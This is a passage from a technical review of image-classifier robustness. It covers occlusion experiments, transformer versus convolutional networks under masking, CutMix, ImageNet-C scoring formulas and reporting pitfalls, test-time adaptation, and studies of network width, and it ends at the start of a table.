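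One can measure the effect of the additions alone by adding them without hiding the object, for example by placing the patch on the background. In an extreme version of this test, Naseer and colleagues shrank each picture to 128 by 128 pixels and put it in a corner of a black frame of 224 by 224. The whole object stayed visible, yet a ResNet-50 scored only 5.4%, while DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, scored 62.9%. Shrinking lowers accuracy somewhat, but a drop that large probably comes mostly from the black surround.

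Another control keeps the mask and varies the fill, so that the same evidence is missing each time. Jain and colleagues found that the dataset's mean colour, a random colour per picture and a random colour per pixel all misled the ResNet about as much as black did. A strong blur misled it less, but blurring doesn't remove all the evidence, and they could still roughly recognise pictures they had blurred all over.

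*OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) tested a classifier on photographs of cars covered with flat grey, smoke, vegetation or rubble. The classifier distinguished 196 types of car and was trained only on uncovered ones. It lost more accuracy under vegetation and rubble than under smoke or grey, and attention maps showed that the textured occluders drew its attention away from the car. A test that uses only grey patches will therefore tend to underestimate how much accuracy a classifier loses under vegetation.

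### Real occluders and human observers

Kassaw and colleagues built the Image Recognition Under Occlusion dataset (IRUO) to test classifiers on real occlusion. They cropped about 88,000 pictures of single objects, in 23 classes, from videos whose labels already gave the degree of occlusion: none (level 0), up to half of the object hidden (level 1) or more than half (level 2). No individual object appears in both the training and the test pictures. They took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further (fine-tuned them) on unoccluded IRUO pictures only.

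For comparison, 20 people each labelled 200 pictures from a sample of 552, with eight for each class at each occlusion level. They answered a series of increasingly narrow questions so that they didn't have to remember all 23 class names. Kassaw and colleagues then dropped the two least accurate observers. The table gives accuracy on this sample. Swin-B is a vision transformer, and Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of pictures.

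| | No occlusion (%) | Up to half hidden (%) | Over half hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 69.6 | 58.7 |
| Swin-B | 91.8 | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 94.0 | 83.7 | 77.2 |
| Human observers | 94.7 | 86.2 | 80.0 |

The best network's accuracy is within three percentage points of the human observers' at both occluded levels. With 184 pictures per level, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap may be zero or twice as large as the measured one.

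The sample is also easier than the full dataset. Kassaw and colleagues kept only sharp, large crops and set the thresholds so that the best models scored about 90% without occlusion. On the full test set of about 26,000 pictures, for which there is no human score, Swin-B falls from 89.1% at level 0 to 59.4% at level 2, and ResNet-50 from 79.3% to 46.8%.

Kassaw and colleagues conclude from the full test set that all the models lose accuracy at about the same rate, so none has an advantage specific to occlusion. This holds well in percentage points, since all fourteen combinations of architecture and training method they tested lose between 29 and 35 points from level 0 to level 2. It holds less well as a proportion of clean accuracy, of which Swin-B keeps 67%, ResNet-50 59% and CompositionalNet 48%. CompositionalNet, a network designed specifically for occluded objects, was the least accurate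 model at every level. Kassaw and colleagues suspect that its earlier successes depended on a much simpler dataset of vehicles.

### Whether artificial occluders rank models like real ones

Images with real occlusion are expensive to collect and label, so Kassaw and colleagues tested whether models rank in the same order under artificial occluders. They covered the unoccluded IRUO pictures with white, black, noise-filled or zebra-striped boxes, or with cut-out objects, and ranked the fourteen models under each type. They conclude that artificial occluders are a reasonable substitute for real ones when ranking models.

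Their statistical evidence is a Friedman test, which treats the six occluder types (one real, five artificial) as judges who each rank the models:

$$Q=\frac{12n}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Big(\bar r_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\Big)^2$$

Here n = 6 is the number of judges, k = 14 is the number of models, and r̄ⱼ is the average rank of model j. If the judges ranked at random, Q would exceed 22.4 only 5% of the time. If they all agreed, Q would be n(k − 1) = 78. Q was 71.0 at level 1 and 65.5 at level 2, so the rankings are clearly not random.

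Rejecting random ranking is a much weaker result than showing that real and artificial occluders rank the models alike, because five of the six rankings come from artificial occluders. If those five were identical and the ranking from real occluders were exactly the reverse, Q would still be 34.7 and the test would still reject random ranking.

Based on the published ranks, clean accuracy alone would have ordered these fourteen models under real occlusion about as well as the best artificial occluder. The rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) between real occluders and each artificial type runs from 0.63 for zebra stripes to 0.95 for black boxes, both at level 2. The correlation between the clean-accuracy ranking and the real-occluder ranking is 0.98 at level 1 and 0.93 at level 2.

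Artificial occluders did not reliably show how much accuracy classifiers lose under real occlusion. At level 1, white boxes lowered Swin-B's accuracy by less than 1 point and ResNet-50's by about 5, while real occluders lowered both by 14. Some of that difference may come from the pictures, since real occlusion tends to happen in crowded scenes that are harder to classify even without occlusion.

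The plain ViT is an exception, coming eighth under real occluders at level 1, with 65.9%, but last under every artificial type, with 36.7% under black boxes. It also did surprisingly poorly on the clean pictures in the human sample (67.4%, against 80.0% on the full test set), so there may have been a problem with that particular network.

### Why transformers may cope better with missing patches

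Some architectures tolerate blacked-out squares far better than others. Naseer and colleagues divided ImageNet pictures into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and set a random selection to zero. With half of the squares gone, the transformer DeiT-S classified 70% of the pictures correctly, while ResNet-50 managed 0.1%, no better than guessing among a thousand classes. The larger DeiT-B still scored 37% with 90% of the squares gone.

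They attribute this to attention. A convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere, so it responds to the edge of a black square as it would to any other edge, and later layers mix that response with those from the object. In a transformer, each token computes a weight for every other token from the contents of both, and takes in information in proportion to those weights. Blank squares can therefore have very little influence. DeiT-B's later layers did concentrate on the visible squares, and its final representation changed less than ResNet-50's. With half of the squares covered, the correlation with the representation of the clean picture was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50.

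This evidence has two weaknesses. DeiT is trained on pictures altered much more heavily than is usual for a ResNet-50, and the black squares coincided exactly with the transformer's tokens. The difference in training probably doesn't explain the gap, because Jain and colleagues gave both architectures the same basic alterations, random crops and mirror images, and the ViT was still misled much less than the ResNet, even when they blacked out the ViT's squares and kept the tokens for them.

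Whether the masks line up with the token grid matters more. When Naseer and colleagues shifted the masks off the grid, the general pattern held, but the very large ViT-L lost a good deal of accuracy. Misaligned masks are harder because they leave fewer tokens untouched. A mask that hides half of the picture in whole token squares leaves 98 of the 196 tokens clean. If the mask is instead a checkerboard with 4-pixel cells, every token is half object and half occluder, so there are no clean tokens for attention to weight more heavily. Transformers also lost most of their lead when Naseer and colleagues used a coarse 4 by 4 grid, presumably because such large blocks often hide everything that identifies the object.

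Kassaw and colleagues found the same weakness in Swin-B, whose tokens start out 4 pixels wide. With 70–90% of the object hidden, it nearly matched a new group of human observers on solid grey boxes, but fell about 9 points further behind them on grids and slanting lines. In a second experiment, it fell further behind people on patterns with cells of 4 pixels or less than on those with cells of 8 or 16. Each experiment divided about 250 pictures among a dozen or more combinations of pattern and coverage, roughly 20 per combination, so only the broad trend is reliable.

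Scattered occluders are even worse for convolutional networks. van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, tested CLIP models on 18 types of vehicle. They covered 0 to 100% of the image, not of the vehicle, in steps of 5 points, and summarised each accuracy curve by its normalised area:

$$\text{NAUC}=\frac{1}{A_0}\cdot\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=0}^{19}\frac{A_i+A_{i+1}}{2}$$

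A₀ is clean accuracy and Aᵢ is accuracy after i steps, so NAUC is the average accuracy over the whole curve as a share of clean accuracy. One comparison is unusually fair because the convolutional RN50x4 and the transformer ViT-B/16 have similar sizes and the same clean accuracy, 34.8%. Under simulated snow, made of grey specks a few pixels wide, the transformer's NAUC was 60.0% and the convolutional network's was 38.2%. When a solid grey area advanced across the picture from the left, the transformer's NAUC was 74.8% and the convolutional network's was 72.2%.

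The number of edges each occlusion adds could explain both results. The advancing grey area adds one straight edge, however much it covers, while the snow adds thousands and Naseer and colleagues' black squares also add many. Real occluders fall in between. On IRUO, Swin-B's lead over ResNet-50 grows only from 10 points without occlusion to 13 points when more than half of the object is hidden. The large gap under black squares therefore exaggerates what a transformer gains when one real object hides another.

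Scattered occluders remained difficult for stronger models. A CLIP-type transformer with 320 million parameters and 81.0% clean accuracy lost about 22 points when vertical bars hid 80% of the picture, and 60 points when rain streaks hid the same share. Larger models in the same family had higher NAUC, but the largest also received pictures twice as wide and twice as high as the smallest did, so the improvement can't be credited to model size alone.

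### Training with masks

An obvious way to prepare a network for occlusion is to cover parts of its training pictures. Cutout puts a grey square over part of each picture. CutMix fills the hole with a piece of another picture and divides the label by area, so a cat picture with 30% of its area replaced by dog is labelled 70% cat and 30% dog. *CutMix* (2019), the paper that introduced this second method, includes a test on ImageNet pictures with either the centre or everything around it blacked out. Cutout and CutMix both improved accuracy considerably, while a third method, Mixup, improved it only slightly. CutMix nearly matched Cutout, although its training pictures contained no blank holes.

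Some of that benefit may be better classification in general. *MergeMix* (2025) gives accuracies for DeiT-S at ten levels of occlusion. CutMix beat training without mixing by 4.7 points on clean pictures, 5.0 points with half of the picture covered and 5.6 points with 90% covered, so nearly all of its lead was there before occlusion. Mixup led by 3.3 points on clean pictures, but that lead was gone with 80% covered. Even without mixing, DeiT-S lost only 7.5 points with half of the picture covered, which is further evidence that its robustness to missing patches doesn't come from CutMix.

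The benefit may disappear with real occluders. Kassaw and colleagues found that with real occluders at level 2, CutMix lowered the accuracy of ResNeXt-50, a convolutional network, from 49.6% to 48.0%. With zebra-striped boxes, it raised accuracy from 26.7% to 48.4%. Someone who tested only with stripes would have concluded that CutMix greatly improves robustness to occlusion.

Training a network on the same masks used in the test gives it a similar advantage. Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on pictures with half of the squares in each blacked out, and its answers then changed much less often when squares were blacked out in testing. The retraining brought black squares into the network's training distribution, though foliage was still outside it.

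The amount of occlusion also matters. Gijzen and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of one transformer on pictures of cars partly covered by grey masks, with a different maximum coverage p for each copy. Each copy did best on test pictures with coverage near its own p. Their method, OASIC, therefore chooses a copy for each test picture. It scores how unusual each region looks compared with clean reference photographs and paints the most unusual regions grey. It then averages the scores to estimate coverage and passes the picture to the copy with the nearest p.

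This raised the area under the accuracy curve by 18.5 points over training on vegetation-covered cars and by 23.7 points over training on clean ones. In a thesis on the same method, Gijzen reports gains of only 6.4 and 16.7 points, so the benefit seems to depend considerably on the setup. The method is weakest at finding the occluder. Its region scores separated vegetation from visible pixels at 0.96 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when 20% of the picture was covered, but at only 0.67 when 80% was covered.

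Fine-tuning on clean pictures can appear to harm robustness because NAUC is the average accuracy over the curve divided by clean accuracy. Van Woerden and colleagues adapted a CLIP model to their vehicles by training only a new output layer. Its clean accuracy rose from 55.6% to 84.0%, while its NAUC under snow fell from 54.0% to 36.0%, which they describe as a trade-off. Multiplying NAUC by clean accuracy recovers the average accuracy, which barely changed, from 30.0% to 30.2%. Fine-tuning the whole network raised the average to 41.5%, although its NAUC of 44.5% was still lower than the original model's. Much of the apparent harm therefore comes from dividing by a higher clean accuracy, as they partly acknowledge. Some of the harm was real, since the model with the new output layer scored 43.1% with snow over 30% of the picture, compared with 49.1% for the original.

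## Running a corruption benchmark and computing its scores

Noise and occlusion tests that researchers design themselves have so many settings that results from two papers are rarely comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich created ImageNet-C to solve this problem by giving everyone the same corrupted images and the same scoring formula. This has only partly worked, because people have since used the images in different ways.

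### The pictures

ImageNet-C starts from ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, which developers don't train on. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption to each picture at five severities, which gives 75 conditions and 3.75 million pictures. They also added one extra type of corruption for each of the four groups, but these extras don't count towards the score.

| Group | Types in the score | Extra type |
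|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | saturation |

Impulse noise is a coloured version of salt-and-pepper noise, and elastic corruption stretches or squeezes small regions of the image. Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruption within each severity level where they could, so every foggy picture has its own fog pattern.

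The extra types are for tuning, so a developer can use speckle noise and spatter to choose between two training methods without fitting the choice to the 15 scored types. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the scored types and ask anyone who does to say so.

Spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens, is about as close to an occluder as snow and frost are. ImageNet-C has no corruption more solid than these three, so its score is very weak evidence of how well a classifier handles occlusion.

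CIFAR-10-C applies the same 15 corruption types, at the same five severities, to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. It runs much faster than ImageNet-C because it has fewer classes and smaller images.

A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures perturbation robustness. It consists of sequences of more than 30 frames in which a picture changes slightly from one frame to the next, for example by sliding one pixel sideways. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the classifier changes its answer:

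$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac{F}{m\,(n-1)}$$

Here F is the total number of changed answers, m is the number of sequences and n is the number of frames in each. In the noise sequences, each noisy frame is compared with the clean first frame instead. AlexNet, a network from 2012, changed its answer in 23.65% of the comparisons under Gaussian noise. ResNet-50 changed its answer 59% as often, in about 14% of the comparisons.

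### From error rates to mCE

To score a classifier f, the tester first measures its error rate on the clean validation pictures, then its error rate E at each severity s of each corruption type c. The corruption error for one type is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Most papers give it as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. The relative version subtracts each network's clean error first:

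$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

Its average over the 15 types is the relative mCE.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruption types from dominating the average. AlexNet's mean error ranges from 56.5% on brightness to 92.3% on impulse noise, so one percentage point of error on brightness counts 1.6 times as much as one on impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would work, but the choice can change a ranking. Suppose network A's error rate is 10 points lower than network B's on brightness, 12 points higher on impulse noise, and the same on every other type. A then has the higher average error but the lower mCE.

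For example, AlexNet's mean error on Gaussian noise is 88.6% and ResNet-50's corruption error is 80%, so ResNet-50's mean error is 0.80 × 88.6 = 70.9%. On clean images, the errors are 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for ResNet-50, so noise adds 45.1 points to AlexNet's error and 47.0 points to ResNet-50's. ResNet-50's relative corruption error is therefore 47.0 / 45.1, or 104%. ResNet-50 makes a fifth fewer errors than AlexNet on noisy images, but its accuracy drops slightly more when noise is added.

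The same thing happens across the whole benchmark, where ResNet-50 scores 76.7 on mCE and 105.0 on relative mCE. Splitting mCE into the errors a network already makes on clean pictures and the errors that corruption adds helps reconcile the two figures. If corruption did no harm, a network's error would equal its clean error in every condition, and its mCE, with AlexNet's published errors as divisors, would be 1.29 times its clean error.

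| | Part of mCE due to clean errors | Part added by corruption | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.3 | 43.7 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 30.9 | 45.8 | 76.7 |

ResNet-50's whole advantage comes from its better clean accuracy. Relative mCE leaves that part out, so it comes to slightly more than 100.

Two of the 15 corruption types, elastic distortion (146) and JPEG compression (132), raise ResNet-50's average from 99.8 to 105.0. JPEG compression adds only 17 points to AlexNet's error, and dividing by such a small number exaggerates differences. The 105.0 is therefore not enough to conclude that ResNet-50 is less robust than AlexNet.

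Relative mCE also penalises accurate networks when a corruption is very strong. Suppose a corruption destroys the picture, so that every network is wrong 99.9% of the time. ResNet-50's error then rises by 76.0 points and AlexNet's by 56.4, which gives ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of 135%, although both networks perform at chance. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness "in itself has barely changed" from AlexNet to ResNet, which fits the numbers better than a claim that robustness declined.

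### Choices that make published scores incomparable

ResNet-50's results on ImageNet-C can appear as an mCE of 76.7, an average error of 61% or an average accuracy of 39%. Reading the mCE as an error rate overstates the error by about 16 points. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard with downloadable models, gives raw accuracy. Its accuracies of 39.48% for ResNet-50 and 21.12% for AlexNet agree well with the error rates in the original ImageNet-C paper.

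The choice of severities makes a bigger difference. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. It scored 86.90% at severity 1 and 56.49% at severity 5. Its average over all five severities was 73.46%, the same figure RobustBench lists for this network. Many other papers report only severity 5, including *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026). Their baselines look much weaker than they are when compared with RobustBench's figures.

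Some researchers add the four extra types to the 15. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses all 19 and drops severity 5. Adding the extra types barely changes AlexNet's mean error, which is 78.9% over 15 types and 78.1% over 19. The main problem is that the extra types are no longer a fair test for a developer who has tuned on them.

Ford and colleagues found that the stored JPEG files and freshly computed corruptions can give very different results. The published AlexNet errors used to compute mCE were measured on the stored files, so dividing errors on freshly corrupted images by them mixes two different tests.

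ImageNet-C images are stored at 224 pixels wide, the usual input size, so they need no resizing. Until May 2022, RobustBench enlarged them to 256 pixels and cropped out the central 224, as is standard for ordinary photographs. This discarded 23% of each image and slightly smoothed the rest. When Croce and colleagues removed the step, the top two entries swapped places.

Networks that take larger inputs need the pictures enlarged, which may improve their scores. *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C*, a public list of published scores, gives an mCE of 31.8 for CAFormer-B36 and 30.8 for its 384-pixel version.

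The number of images per condition also varies. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes the full set of 50,000, but RobustBench's example commands for ImageNet use 5,000, as do several papers on adaptation. At 40% accuracy, a random sample of 5,000 has a standard error of 0.7 points. Averaging over 75 conditions reduces this error less than averaging over 75 independent samples would, because every condition contains the same images, and an image that is hard to classify in one condition tends to be hard in the others.

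A new method needs a baseline trained with the same code, because the baseline's score can vary between codebases. *The Many Faces* (2021) reports an mCE of 80.6 for a ResNet-50 trained with a different codebase, 3.9 points worse than the usual 76.7. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out in the ImageNet-C repository that this affects the comparison for Patch Uniform, a training method that scored 74.3. Its developers started from 80.6, so the method gained 6.3 points, rather than the 2.4 suggested by a comparison with the usual baseline.

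A tester can avoid most of these problems by publishing the clean error and all 75 raw error rates, along with the input size and the source of the images. Readers can then compute whichever score they need.

### Models that adapt during the test

All the scores so far are for a frozen network, whose parameters stay the same during the test. In test-time adaptation, the network adjusts to the test pictures as they arrive, without using their labels. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car whose network learned from clear daylight scenes and then has to handle snow or fog.

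The simplest method changes only the batch normalisation layers. Such a layer takes each activation a in a channel, subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

$$\hat a=\gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

A frozen network uses the μ and σ stored from training. BN-adapt replaces them with the mean and standard deviation of the current test batch. If low contrast halves every activation in a channel, the batch's mean and standard deviation also halve, so the layer's output is the same as for the clean pictures. Real corruptions are messier, but many shift or rescale activations in roughly this way.

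A second method, TENT, does the same and also adjusts γ and β after each batch to reduce the entropy of the predictions:

$$H(p)=-\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c$$

Here p_c is the probability the network assigns to class c. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99–1 prediction has an entropy of 0.06, so TENT makes the network more confident by minimizing entropy. It needs no labels, so it can also make the network more confident in a wrong answer.

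Guha Majumdar and Saha compared both methods with the frozen WideResNet, using batches of 200 images. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

| Severity | Frozen | BN-adapt | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90 | 90.37 | 90.87 |
| 3 | 74.92 | 86.50 | 87.55 |
| 5 | 56.49 | 79.56 | 81.42 |
| Average of all five | 73.46 | 85.63 | 86.75 |

BN-adapt alone provides over 90% of TENT's average gain. The benefit is nearly twice as large at severity 5 (24.9 points) as over all severities (13.3 points), so results from severity 5 alone can overstate the average benefit. Each method lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, nearly all of them mild changes of brightness, fog or contrast that the frozen network already handled well.

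They also tested EATA, which adapts only on pictures that pass certain filters, and it did almost exactly as well as BN-adapt. They suggest that the filter for reliable predictions leaves too few pictures to learn from. A more likely cause is a second filter, which discards any prediction whose cosine similarity to the running average prediction exceeds 0.05. If that average is spread evenly over ten classes, even a fully confident prediction has a similarity of 0.32, so the filter rejects nearly everything. The result is therefore probably due to this threshold rather than to EATA in general.

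On ImageNet-C the effect is large enough that an ordinary network that adapts can outrank a frozen one trained with far more elaborate methods. HyperAI's *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation On Imagenet C* lists a ResNet-50 at an mCE of 65.0 when it takes its normalisation statistics from eight images, 62.2 with full BN-adapt, and 50.5 with a method that trains on its own predictions. The best frozen ResNet-50 on Hendrycks and Dietterich's leaderboard, which combines two elaborate training methods, scores 53.6.

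The two scores measure different abilities. A frozen network classifies each picture on its own, so its score measures how well it handles a corruption using only that picture. An adapting network's answer also depends on the other pictures in the batch and, with TENT, on earlier batches. In the usual protocol, all of those pictures have the same corruption at the same severity, so the network gets a large unlabelled sample of the condition being tested. This setup is realistic for a camera that spends an hour in fog, but much less realistic for a website that receives unrelated photographs from thousands of people.

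Mixing the corruptions shows how much depends on this. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (2026) fed a vision transformer one image at a time and alternated between groups of corruptions. The performance of one existing method, M2A, collapsed, with an error of 89.6% on ImageNet-C, while the paper's own method had an error of 39.7%. The paper also compared optimisers and learning rates on ImageNet-C itself and reported the best. The four extra corruption types exist to prevent this kind of tuning.

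Adaptation can also go wrong slowly, which Maharana and colleagues say happens when the network's early mistakes feed into its later updates and accumulate, or when it gradually loses what it learned in training. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse over 256 batches, but a deployed system may run for much longer. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* repeats the standard test sequence 20 times for this reason.

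An average can also hide a drop in accuracy on some corruptions. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an adaptation method called TDA barely changed CLIP's average accuracy on ImageNet-C, from 25.7% to 25.8%. Accuracy rose from 33.0% to 38.8% on pixelated pictures but fell from 13.0% to 9.6% under Gaussian noise, so someone choosing a model for a noisy camera would be better off without TDA.

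### Current scores

The strongest frozen networks now do far better than ResNet-50. *DINOv3* compares several large pretrained networks by keeping each one frozen and training only a linear classifier on its output. The middle column of the table below is again 1.29 times the clean error, the mCE each network would have if corruption did not increase its error.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE if corruption did no harm | Actual mCE |
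|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 15.0 | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 13.8 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 16.4 | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 14.1 | 30.0 |
| ResNet-50 (Hendrycks and Dietterich) | 76.1 | 30.9 | 76.7 |

Corruption adds only 4.6 points to DINOv3's mCE, compared with 45.8 for ResNet-50. Here the improvement is much larger than clean accuracy alone would explain. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean pictures, yet corruption adds 15.9 points to its mCE. These scores don't show whether the large networks were trained on pictures with similar corruptions.

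The DINOv3 team tested at 448 or 512 pixels. If they used the stored ImageNet-C files, they had to enlarge 224-pixel pictures, while the clean pictures could keep their finer detail, so some of the added error would come from lost resolution. They also chose the linear classifier's settings on the clean validation pictures, from which the ImageNet-C pictures were made. This probably gave them only a small advantage, because they had few settings to choose from.

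*Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C* reports an mCE of 28.2 for DINOv2's largest network, rather than 24.1, though both scores come from a frozen network with a linear classifier. Input size may explain part of the difference. This 4.1-point difference for the same network is larger than the gap between DINOv3 and PEcore, so we can't tell which of two good networks is more robust by comparing scores from different papers.

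Leaderboards lag behind newer models. As of May 2026, RobustBench's best entry for ImageNet-C was a DeiT-B transformer from 2022 with 67.55% accuracy, while DINOv3's mCE corresponds to an average accuracy of roughly 84 to 86%. On CIFAR-10-C, RobustBench's best entry is a set of compressed networks from Diffenderfer and colleagues, with 92.78% accuracy on corrupted pictures and 96.56% on clean ones. This gap of less than 4 points leaves little room for CIFAR-10-C to separate the best models.

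Several papers from 2026 report new ImageNet-C scores, but for networks that adapt during testing. *IMSE* (2026), for example, reports that a ViT-Base network's average accuracy rose from 67.3% to 74.9% in a test where the corruption changes gradually. This result can't be ranked against DINOv3's score because the protocol, network and metric all differ.

### Whether pictures at severity 5 are still recognisable

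Hendrycks and Dietterich say that their corruptions range "from negligible to pulverizing". Zaigrajew and colleagues left out severity 5 because it often obscures the object. If nobody could tell what a picture shows, we would learn nothing about the classifier from an error on it.

DINOv3's score suggests that most of these pictures still contain enough information. Its average error over all 75 conditions is at most about 16%, and its clean error is 11.6%. Even if severities 1 to 4 did no harm at all, so that every added error fell at severity 5, its average error there would be about 33%. It must therefore classify at least two thirds of the severity 5 pictures correctly, out of a thousand possible classes. (This assumes that corruption never makes the network more accurate.)

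That is an average over 15 types, and a few types could still be much worse. People might also do worse than the networks, since networks can use fine detail that people ignore. A tester who relies on severity 5 should have a few people label a sample of each type. If people mostly fail on a type, low scores on it are little evidence of a network's weaknesses, and the relative mCE is distorted in the way described for destroyed pictures.

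## Testing whether a larger network is more robust

Leaderboards can't show how much size contributes to robustness, because the networks on them also differ in design, training data and input resolution. To isolate the effect of size, an experimenter has to change it and keep everything else fixed. This is easy with a small network, since width is one number in the code. For large networks, researchers mostly compare published models from the same family or remove parts of a trained network.

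### Controls for a width comparison

The experimenter trains several networks with different numbers of units per layer (widths), keeping depth, training pictures, optimiser and input size the same. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Its best value can change with width, so each width needs its own learning-rate search, using only clean validation pictures.

Many studies train every network for the same number of epochs, or passes through the training set. A wide network often fits the training set in fewer epochs than a narrow one, so the narrow network may still be improving when training stops. Stopping every network at the same training loss removes this difference in fit but gives the narrow network more epochs. An experimenter who saves a copy of each network every few epochs can make both comparisons.

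Each width also needs several random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training pictures. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation s, the difference between two averages over n seeds has a standard error of s√(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, each width needs about

$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

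seeds. The corrupted test pictures should be the same for every network.

Suppose a narrow network scores 96% on clean pictures and 80% on noisy ones, and a wide network scores 98% and 82%. The wide network is 2 points more accurate on noisy pictures, but it has the same lead on clean ones, and both networks lose 16 points to the noise. Seeing this requires the clean scores as well as the noisy ones.

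The drop in accuracy is also a biased measure, since a more accurate network can lose more accuracy when noise destroys the pictures. Some papers report the share of clean accuracy that a network keeps. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors, describes this share as independent of absolute performance, but also finds a linear relationship between the two.

It is therefore best to compare networks at equal clean accuracy, which the saved copies make possible. Plotting each copy's corrupted accuracy against its clean accuracy gives one curve per width. If the wide network's curve is higher at the same clean accuracy, its advantage goes beyond better classification in general. However, the two copies compared will usually have trained for different lengths of time.

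### The MNIST study

Kumar's study of noisy and partly covered digits meets some of these conditions. Its networks each have one hidden layer, so their designs differ only in width. Kumar repeated each experiment with three seeds.

The networks in the robustness test tell 4s from 9s. A network with h hidden units has 784h weights and h biases in the hidden layer, then h weights and one bias in the output unit:

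$$784h+h+h+1=786h+1$$

The networks with 24, 48 and 64 units have 18,865, 37,729 and 50,305 parameters. MNIST's standard training set contains 11,791 fours and nines, the same as the number of parameters in a 15-unit network. All three networks therefore have more parameters than training images, and the study compares a smaller surplus with larger ones. Kumar also trained networks with 2 to 12 units, and their corruption scores would show whether anything changes when the surplus first appears.

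For the occlusion test, Kumar set a random 7 by 7 patch of each digit to zero. The F1 score, which is close to accuracy when two classes are equally common and equally hard, was 0.847 with 24 units, 0.860 with 48 and 0.862 with 64. Going from 24 to 64 units removed about a tenth of the errors, and nearly all of that improvement came from the increase to 48.

Kumar calls the larger networks "significantly more resilient" but reports no significance test. With three seeds per width, a gap of 0.015 reaches the 5% level only if the standard deviation between seeds is below about 0.007. By the rule above, detecting such a gap reliably takes about 7 seeds per width if the standard deviation is 0.01, and 28 if it is 0.02. Networks this small train quickly, so running dozens of seeds would take little time. On the same two digits, Kumar saw 12 units outperform 16 on clean pictures, so a small difference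 between widths isn't reliable evidence that one is better.

The Gaussian noise test compared only networks of 24 and 64 units, and the larger networks did better at every noise level. This is weaker evidence than independent tests would give, because every level used the same networks and digits. If the 64-unit networks happened to train well, they would do better at every level.

Some or all of the gap may have existed before the corruption. Kumar notes that clean performance kept improving slightly up to 64 units, but gives the clean scores only in a plot. If the 64-unit network's clean F1 is also 0.015 higher, the patches harmed both networks equally.

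The training schedule may also have favoured the wider network. Kumar trained every network for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.03, the highest of the six rates tried. Every width scored best at that rate, so a higher rate or longer training might have improved the scores further, perhaps more for the narrow networks.

In MNIST, the corner pixels are black in every training image. If black is stored as 0, the first-layer weights from those pixels keep their random starting values, because each training step changes a weight in proportion to its input. Gaussian noise makes these pixels nonzero, so it reaches the rest of the network through untrained weights. The difference in robustness between networks of two widths may therefore depend partly on how the weights were initialized. Adding noise only to pixels that vary in the training set would show how much of the difference comes from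 this.

Kumar also infers redundancy from these scores without testing a pruned network under corruption. Extra width doesn't protect a network against every disturbance. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) varied width from 64 to 1,024 units on MNIST at constant depth, but flipped random bits in the stored weights rather than altering the images. At a flip rate of one in 100,000, the widest network's accuracy dropped by nearly 40%, while the narrowest network's held up, so the surplus units did not make up for the damage. A wide network has more weights to damage, since making two adjoining layers 16 times as wide puts 256 times as many weights between them.

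### Model size on ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich based their remark about redundancy on two families of larger networks, DenseNets and ResNeXts. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. A ResNeXt is a ResNet whose main convolutions run in parallel groups. The table also includes two other comparisons from their results. Its last column is mCE minus 1.29 times the clean error, which is the part of mCE that corruption adds.

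| Change | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | Part of mCE added by corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
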